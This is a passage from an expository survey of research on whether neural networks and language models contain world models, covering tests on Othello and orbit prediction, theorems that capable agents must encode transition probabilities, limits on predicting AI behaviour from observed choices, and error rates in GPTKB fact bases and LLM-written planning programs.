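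Two versions of Othello-GPT showed a similar contrast. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both parts of distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.65 and 0.27 on the two parts of distinction. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 5 per cent for the one trained on championship games. The results for the network trained on random games agree with the evidence from probes and interventions, and were obtained without examining the network's internals.

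Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Each clue, such as "A sits in seat 1", reduces the number of possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, so it scored 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current models would perform.

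### What a network learns from a few examples

People often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, but a network could do well on the first without having learned anything that helps with the second. Similarly, in the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses and also applied to many problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

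Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner must favour some over others when it goes beyond them. This tendency is its inductive bias, and the test relies on it. If a network has learned a model of some world, it should favour rules that depend on the state of that world.

An inductive bias probe checks this. The researchers invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, train a separate copy of the network on each, and see how the copies generalize to other inputs. This differs from the probes used on Othello-GPT, which read activations.

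Let φ(x) be the state that belongs to an input x, and let m_D(x) be the prediction for x from the copy trained on dataset D. The indicator 1(a, b) is 1 if a and b are equal and 0 otherwise, and E stands for the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. If there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, the inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)],

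and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)].

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different predictions.

For example, on the street with five junctions, the histories R and RRL both end at junction 2, and RR and RRRL both end at junction 3. Each dataset assigns an answer to each junction but shows it for only one history per junction, R for junction 2 and RRRL for junction 3. The table gives three imaginary learners' predictions for R, RRL, RR and RRRL, in that order. The third learner predicts 0 when its two examples conflict.

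| Answers for junctions 2 and 3 | Generalises by junction | Generalises by last move | Generalises by valid next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| **R-IB** | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **D-IB** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first learner is ideal, but its D-IB is only 1/2 because the two junctions have the same answer in half the datasets. The second learner splits each junction in two and partly merges the junctions with each other. The third merges them completely, since both allow a move to the left or right.

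Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested a transformer, the design behind the GPT models, on logs from a street like this one, with an extra move for staying put. It always predicted a valid next move, but scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An older design, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, and it scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A copy with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures the training had not helped.

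Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks keep just enough of the state to work out the valid next moves, as the third learner does. Consistent with this, the transformer's D-IB was lower for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than for pairs with different legal moves (0.63). When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct.

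This is compatible with the success of linear probes on Othello-GPT, because the inductive bias probe instead measures whether a network relies on the board by default after 100 examples of a new task. Training on Othello still helped with some new tasks. The transformer predicted which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6 per cent accuracy with that training and 75.4 per cent without it.

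### Orbits and forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded every body's coordinates at intervals of a week or six months and turned them into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet doesn't move.

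In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. These quantities vary continuously, so the researchers used a more general form of the inductive bias probe and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network did badly. Its copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

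A more direct test used Newton's law of gravitation. The force between a planet and the Sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict the size and direction of this force for the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that simply used the two most similar known states predicted them well, so the examples contained enough information.

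They then trained the network on the size of the force in about 10,000 systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions, which is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of data, which they call galaxies. Three of the resulting laws were:

- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂)))

The other two formulas were no closer to Newton's law. The same search returned the correct law all five times for the oracle. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe one network, and a search that is allowed to use sines and exponentials will find some formula for almost any numbers. The variety is good evidence that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but weaker evidence that the network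 uses several laws.

### Was the test fair?

The oracle may have had information the network lacked, which could explain some of the network's errors in the size of the force. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so it is hard to infer from the recorded coordinates. This can't explain the poor force vectors in our solar system, because the researchers had scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and gave it two known values from each test orbit. It still failed, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

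Another doubt is whether the result applies to large language models, since the network was small and trained only on orbits, whereas they are trained on a great deal of physics. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. The masses are constant within one orbit, so anyone who guessed that the outcome was gravitational force could have calculated the rest from a single known value.

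Most of the three models' predictions for the five systems were poor. The formulas fitted to those predictions confirmed this, although they were simpler than the formulas for the specialised network. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise that it applied. The sample was small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

Treating Newtonian mechanics as the one correct model is also questionable. In the main simulation, the planets did not attract one another, and the researchers computed their paths by solving Kepler's equation. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, and a network could predict all of them without representing force. Failing a test for Newton's model therefore does not show that a network has no model.

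### Kepler's model and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the tokens. At the start of training, a network has no information about which bins are adjacent, such as 3,000 and 3,001. The orbit network had not fully learned this even after 20 billion tokens. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the network's token representations had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this poorly is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

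Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors accumulate when a network continued from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much more stable. With suitable noise, they predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

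The researchers used linear probes to look for Newton's model and found that whether it appeared depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's activations (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

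The second result is less surprising in the light of how Newton's laws work over a short interval Δt. If a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a network given only two positions has to calculate the last term to predict the curve. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network that predicts accurately under this restriction almost has to compute something like the force. The researchers chose the restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

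The Keplerian network predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This complicates Sutskever's argument that a network which predicts well must have captured the process behind its data. Both networks captured something true, but the more accurate one had the less fundamental model. An ellipse correctly describes the path of a single planet around its sun, but it would be wrong if a second star passed nearby, while Newton's laws would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to generalise to situations far from its training data, but their evidence comes only from probes on familiar kinds of orbit. Their set-up was also simpler than the original, with one planet at a time and a sun of the same mass in every system.

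Other researchers have changed the training more directly. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, after its designers had built in his laws of motion. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original task of predicting tokens but added an extra output trained to give each body's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts improved even though they didn't use this output, so the extra task must have changed what the rest of the network learned. Adding a module that calculates the next movement from the bodies' relative positions and motions also helped.

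But Christou and colleagues found that a more accurate reading of a physical quantity, or of the acceleration at one moment, did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. A network can contain a correct quantity and make little use of it, as some of the chess and planning networks seem to do. The researchers' method also requires physics that is already known, because they calculated angular momentum from the simulator's true masses and velocities.

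### Known structure

Like the tests on board games, these tests required the researchers to know the structure beforehand, here the street map and the simulated solar systems. Even Liu and colleagues could identify two different models only because they thought to look for ellipses as well as forces. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to propose a world model before testing for it. If the network fails the test, the result does not show what it uses instead.

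Part of the method, testing compression or whether a network respects state, requires knowing only that two inputs describe the same situation. Vafa and colleagues cite Yan, Chen and Cho, who found that language models make inconsistent predictions about a molecule when it is written in different notations. A chemist can recognise that two notations describe the same molecule without knowing the property being predicted, so inconsistent predictions reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. If the predictions agree, they may still both be wrong.

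## The proof that capable agents must contain a world model

The tests on street routes and orbits examined one network at a time and could find only models that somebody had thought to look for. A general proof that every sufficiently capable system must contain a correct model of its world would avoid both problems, because people could then infer the model from the capability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. The theorem challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

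### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the world is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability Pₛₛ′(a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a depends only on s, a and s′, and never changes. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state exactly and follows a deterministic policy, a fixed rule that turns a goal and the history so far into an action.

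The town with four junctions fits this description even if one of its streets becomes unreliable. Suppose the street between A and B has a lifting bridge. A driver who sets out from A for B gets across with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays at A.

In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about a certain state, perhaps with a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal puts several of these in a fixed order, such as "go to C, then to A, then cross to B at the first attempt", and its depth is the number of parts. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them.

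Real agents are not perfect, so the theorem assumes only a limit on how often they fail, regardless of how engineers built or trained them. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

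### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof works by giving a procedure that extracts the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to find out what an agent's choices imply about the bridge. The car is at C, and the agent can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

- the low goal: set out first for D, then go to A and attempt the bridge ten times, returning to A between attempts, with at most k successful crossings;
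- the high goal: set out first for B, then make the same ten attempts, with more than k successful crossings.

The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed. It can only choose which result to bet on, and its first move shows which it has chosen. If p is the probability of crossing, the number of crossings X in n attempts follows the binomial distribution,

P(X = r) = n! / (r!(n − r)!) × pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

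With p = 0.7 and ten attempts, the chances near the middle are:

| k | At most k crossings | More than k crossings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | high |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | high |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | low |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | low |

The questioner raises k from 0 until the agent switches from the high goal to the low one. An optimal agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. This works because the switch comes at the median number of crossings, which is always within one of the mean, np. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point first, so it would return 0.65. The car never has to move, since the questioner only needs to know what the agent would do first. Repeating the questions for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

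A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may pick either goal as long as the one it picks is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

### The error bound

The theorem covers any agent whose failure rate is at most δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its policy fully determines a set of estimates P̂ₛₛ′(a) that satisfy

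|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), where n is the depth of the goal. A goal of ten attempts at the bridge has depth 21, because the first move counts as one part and each attempt counts as two. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √(0.42/10), or about 0.2.

For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that does much worse than an optimal one must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate stays bounded over very long goals. But the goals may have to be very long. With δ = 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for the bridge only once the depth reaches 8,401, which means 4,200 attempts.

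Rare events are the hardest to recover. With ten attempts, an optimal agent bets on "no crossings at all" whenever p is below about 0.067, and the procedure then returns zero. An agent could be perfect at goals of this depth without distinguishing a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a limited horizon does not need to learn such transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the model to prevent accidents.

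They also prove that the result fails for agents that must achieve every goal immediately after their first action. Even an optimal policy for such an agent puts no limit on the transition probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is best for each set of target states. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whether the chance of success was 0.1 or 0.9. The orbit network, which predicted well from the wrong law, is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it pursued no goals.

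### Older versions of the idea

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model, but it might assign the same action to every state. For example, a blind that is always shut keeps a room equally dark whatever the weather, but contains no information about the weather. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this problem to the exception for one-step goals, since a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control but fails at tasks that need several coordinated steps.

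Richens and Everitt had already proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent which keeps performing well when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned a causal model, one that represents what causes what. In the later theorem, the environment stays fixed and the goals change, so the agent needs less knowledge. Suppose a warning light is on whenever a bridge is up. An agent can plan every trip without knowing which controls the other, because the difference matters only if someone switches the light on by hand.

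### What "contain" means

By the theorem, the policy determines the transition probabilities, so anyone with the whole policy would have enough information to simulate the world. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Some look-up tables would also count as containing a world model, such as the table of 192 stored answers for the four-junction town, because one could work out all the streets by comparing its entries. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider it unhelpful to count such tables.

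The extraction procedure has advantages over a probe. It doesn't need the agent's activations, so it could work on a system whose owner keeps them secret. It also doesn't require anyone to train a classifier on correct labels. The questioner needs a list of the states and actions but not the rules that connect them, whereas the tests on Othello and Manhattan required those rules.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training. The average error in the extracted probabilities was:

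| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extraction still worked well for the better-trained ones, which suggests that good average performance can be enough. However, the experiment is weak evidence about agents in general, because it tested whether the procedure could recover a model from agents that had explicitly learned one through exploration and used it to choose actions. Using deeper goals soon stopped improving the results, presumably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

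### Agents that gamble or cannot see

The original theorem does not cover agents that choose at random or worlds that the agent only partly sees. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the low and high goals would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer could learn nothing from its choices.

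The extension to partly observed worlds is odd. Suppose the car's windows are covered and the agent never knows where it is. It can still do as well as possible by choosing its first move and then driving at random, because it will eventually attempt the bridge from A ten times. To choose that first move, it only needs to know the probability of crossing. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals, which refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the town. The result might also be false if speed mattered.

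Nayebi defines the goals by observations instead, and limits the agent's average shortfall rather than its failure rate on every goal. An agent might have to bet on whether it will see the bridge raised when it arrives. A simple bet for or against shows only whether the agent puts the probability above one half, since 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's choices on all such bets can leave its predictions undetermined.

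The remedy is to offer the agent the same bet against lotteries with known odds. If it prefers the bridge to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning, but prefers one with an 85 per cent chance to the bridge, its probability for the bridge is likely between the two. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered predictions is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

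### Competence has to be tested

All these results assume an agent that is known to be competent, and somebody has to establish that by testing. This is hard because δ compares the agent with the best possible one, and nobody can calculate how well the best agent would do without knowing the transition probabilities. A tester who sees the agent succeed 90 per cent of the time can be fairly sure that δ is at most about 0.1. But near the switching point, the goals in the proof are hard for any agent. At k = 7, even the best possible agent would succeed only 62 per cent of the time, so a tester could conclude only that its δ is at most about 0.38.

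Testing the agent on the goals in the proof would also make the theorem unnecessary, because the tester would have to watch the car attempt the bridge repeatedly and could count how often it got across. The theorem is more useful if we have another reason to think the agent is competent at those goals, such as its success at many similar ones.

The guarantee also covers only the tasks an agent is competent at, so it would not have covered the streets that the depot's delivery system got wrong. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent represents distinctions its goals never test. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it excludes irreversible accidents, which an agent can't learn about and a tester can't check by repeated attempts.

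The procedure returns a model even if the agent is less competent than people think. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. One can't tell which is the case from the agent's answers alone.

### The medical AI

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that it often isn't possible to predict what an AI will do somewhere new, even if testing has gone well and its beliefs about its training environment are all correct. They assume that the AI chooses whatever its world model predicts will have the best result, and they use "belief" for any probability that follows from this model.

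In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The result, 1 for good and 0 for bad, depends on the treatment and on the patient's blood pressure, which has two levels. The AI has learned the exact effects of both treatments in its training population. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

Bellot and colleagues give two models that the AI might have. In both there are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor an observer can tell apart directly. Worked out type by type, the results for treatments 0 and 1, in that order, are:

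| Type | Natural blood pressure | Results without the drug (both models) | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | level 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | level 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | level 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | level 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Good results** | | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 2 |

Without the drug, the models make the same predictions, and an AI with either of them would choose treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with the first model would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. Nobody has seen these patients at level 1, so no amount of data from the training population could show which model the AI has.

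Observation still narrows the possibilities. For patients on the drug, let Δ be the average result the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the average it expects from treatment 0. With no data, Δ could be anywhere from −1 to 1, but the training data limit it to between −0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit is the share of patients who are at level 1 and do well on treatment 1 (0.4), plus the share who are at level 1 and do badly on treatment 0 (0.2), minus 1. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if this limit were above zero. Here that would require more than half the patients to be at level 1 naturally, but only 40 per cent are.

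This is consistent with the theorem about capable agents, which covers new goals in the same world rather than changes to the world. If prescribing the second drug were one of the AI's actions, and the AI were competent at a wide range of goals that involved prescribing it, the AI's choices would reveal its predictions of the drug's effects.

Bellot and colleagues prove, however, that if the AI learns only that something about a variable will change, and not how, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision it might then make. They obtain a similar result for fairness. On one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex. If people in the original group average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might believe that the change of group would alter the expected result by anything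 from −0.6 to +0.4. This range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair. The range is also too wide to show that the AI believes they are nearly fair.

Observers can narrow the range of possible decisions by watching the same AI in several environments where people have fixed different variables. Reliable knowledge of which variables affect which others can help too.

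## Facts and programs written by language models

If the medical AI had written down its model, doctors could have looked up what it predicted for patients on the second drug. Language models can write out much of what they have learned as lists of facts or as programs that simulate part of the world. A simulation program is an explicit world model, while a list of facts is a knowledge representation but usually not a world model, because it doesn't describe how anything changes. People can read and correct both more easily than they can a model's activations, but a language model writes claims much faster than people can check them.

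### A fact base made from answers

Machine-readable facts are often written as triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The object can be a plain value, such as a date, or another entity. That entity can be the subject of other triples, so the facts form a network.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, followed these links to extract a fact base called GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They began by asking the model for triples about one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The objects included MIT, with which he was affiliated, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born. The model identified which objects were named entities, and the researchers asked it for triples about each of those, continuing until the network was ten layers deep. Most tests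 of a model's knowledge cover only topics the testers thought of. This method also finds others, such as people's hobbies, for which Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained fact base, has no category.

The run took 27 hours and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, at a cost of $3,500 including trial runs. To estimate how many triples were true, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 at random. For each, they searched the web for the subject and object and gave the top five snippets to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B. It judged 31 per cent of the triples true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false. "Plausible" means the snippets were consistent with the triple but did not confirm it. The share of correct triples could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 93 per cent, even if the judge made no mistakes.

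The researchers have since repeated the exercise with stronger models. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, used GPT-4.1, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, used GPT-5.1 for version 2.0. For both versions, people also checked a smaller sample by hand:

| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
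|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| AI judge, 1,000 triples: true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| implausible | 1% | not used | 1.2% |
| false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Human judges: true | – | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |
| false | – | 14% of 100 | 2.0% of 200 |

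The share of confirmed triples rose steeply. The share of false triples is harder to compare because the judge used for the first version left most triples undecided.

Version 2.0 also tries to determine which entity a name refers to. Earlier versions mostly identified entities by name, so facts about the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* were grouped together. Version 2.0 gives every entity its own number and a short description. When a name comes up in a new triple, the model is given the triple and up to five similar entities already in the base, and decides whether the name refers to one of them. The base listed 365 eurozone members when entities were identified by name alone. Version 2.0 lists 30, and the true number is 21. In hand checks, 98 of 100 merges of identical names were correct, as were 91 of 100 merges of different names.

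A wrong merge can make a true fact false without changing its wording, so a checker has to know what each name refers to. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples the AI judge rated true fell from 92.8 to 80.0 per cent when it saw them without descriptions of their subjects, and the share it rated false rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent.

### How errors spread

NELL, an earlier machine-built fact base, extracted facts from web pages and used them to learn how to extract more, so its errors affected what it learned later. GPTKB's models don't learn from the triples they produce, but their errors can still multiply, because an invented entity can become the subject of new questions. GPTKB's first version included fictional characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", which the model had apparently produced by counting upwards. The share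 of entities that the judge could verify fell with distance from the starting point and levelled off at about 70 per cent in the tenth layer. In version 2.0, the model's description of a new entity is included in later prompts about it, so a mistake in the description could affect everything the model later writes about that entity.

Some faults can be found without outside evidence. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, but only 8,000 of the first version's 318,000 spouse triples had a counterpart in the other direction. The missing triples make the knowledge base incomplete rather than unsound. The same version listed the River Elbe under several names, with lengths of 1,094 and 1,091 kilometres, which can't both be right. Such comparisons find contradictions and gaps, but they miss any error the model makes consistently.

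The base is also an imperfect record of the model it came from. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* notes that the first version came from a single run, in English only, from one starting entity. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, about half of the runs gave roughly 21 triples and about a third gave roughly 38. Within the first group, two runs shared on average only about two-thirds of their triples, counting exact matches. Hu and colleagues say that "belief base" would be as good a name as "knowledge base".

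### How many triples to check

Suppose someone wants to estimate the share of false triples to within two percentage points. If p is the true share, E the acceptable margin and n the number of randomly chosen triples, then for 95 per cent confidence

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

With E = 0.02, the answer depends on how common errors are:

| Share of false triples | Triples to check |
|---|---|
| 2% | 189 |
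| 14% | 1,157 |
| 25% | 1,801 |
| 50% | 2,401 |

Someone with no idea of the error rate should plan to check 2,401 triples, the worst case, which takes about 40 hours at a minute each. The size of the knowledge base hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The formula assumes that the checkers never make mistakes and can decide every case.

A margin of two percentage points is wide when the error rate is low. People checked 200 triples from version 2.0 and found four that were false. The margin-of-error formula is unreliable for so few errors, but an exact calculation puts the true error rate between about 0.5 and 5 per cent. Version 2.0 could therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.9 million false triples.

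A random sample also does not show where most of the errors are. At a rate of 2 per cent, version 2.0 would contain about 770,000 false triples, and a sample of 2,401 would identify only about 48 of them. If all 1,000 triples about some rare disease were false, they would add less than 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate, and the sample would probably include none of them. Even someone whose questions range over the whole base would encounter errors in more than 2 per cent of answers if each answer depended on several triples. If an answer depends on ten triples and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent.

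Checking every triple by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about 320 working years. An AI judge could do it much faster, but even one that is usually right is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of false triples and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones. If 2 per cent of the triples in version 2.0 are false, it would flag about 2.6 million triples, nearly three-quarters of them true, and miss about 77,000 false ones.

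The AI and human judges of GPTKB gave similar overall figures. For version 1.5, both judged about 75 per cent of triples true. The AI judged 19.5 per cent false and people 14 per cent, but the margin of error for a sample of 100 is about seven points, so chance could explain the difference. However, similar totals don't show that the judges agree about particular triples. If each called 20 triples in 100 false with no overlap, they would disagree about 40. An AI judge may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the facts.

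In a random sample of 1,000 entities from version 2.0, 36.8 per cent were missing from Wikidata. Checkers could find no evidence for 4.6 per cent of these new entities, compared with 2.0 per cent in the hand-checked sample of all entities, so it makes sense to check the new entities first. But they are also the hardest to check, because other sources are least likely to cover them.

### A program with a missing line

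A driver needs more than facts about a bridge to predict what will happen if someone raises it. A language model can write a simulator for this, or a planning model that lists the conditions and effects of each action. The researcher gives the language model a description of the situation and a template for the program, and it fills in the states, actions, conditions and effects. A separate program called a planner can then search for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

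In the four-junction town, cars can cross the lifting bridge from A to B only when it is down. A language model might write:

```
def lower_bridge(state):
    state["bridge"] = "down"

def cross_bridge(state):
    if state["car"] == "A":
        state["car"] = "B"
```

The program runs without errors, but the second action lacks a precondition. Its test should be `if state["car"] == "A" and state["bridge"] == "down"`. If the car is at A, the bridge is up and the goal is to reach B, the right plan is to lower the bridge and then cross. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will skip lowering the bridge and send the car into the river.

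If every test starts with the bridge down, the faulty program gives the right answer every time. In the terms used for the street map, the program is unsound, because it allows a move that is impossible in the world. An unnecessary precondition would instead make the program incomplete, so the planner would miss some workable plans. Anyone who knows about bridges can spot the fault in a few lines of code, but it would be much easier to miss in a program with hundreds of actions, because a precondition is missing and the lines that are there are correct.

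### Execution, structure and meaning

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs that run also describe the right situation. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written scenarios into partially observable stochastic games. In these games, several players act at once, chance can affect the result, and each player may see only part of the game. The scenarios included nine simple games with known rules, 11 open-ended decisions (over scarce resources, for instance) and 14 situations that depend on local culture.

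The researchers applied three kinds of check. The execution check runs the program and tests whether it is consistent, for example whether the probabilities after each action add up to 1. The structure check compares its states and transitions with those of a reference model. For the nine games, the researchers had written the reference themselves. They matched up states, players and actions that had different names, and followed both models for up to three moves. If C is the share of the reference that the program reproduces and P is the share of the program that the reference supports, the score is

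F1 = 2CP / (C + P).

The check of meaning uses a list of things that the program should include and unsupported assumptions that it should avoid. Applied to the bridge, the three checks have different blind spots:

| Check | Would it catch the missing precondition? | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
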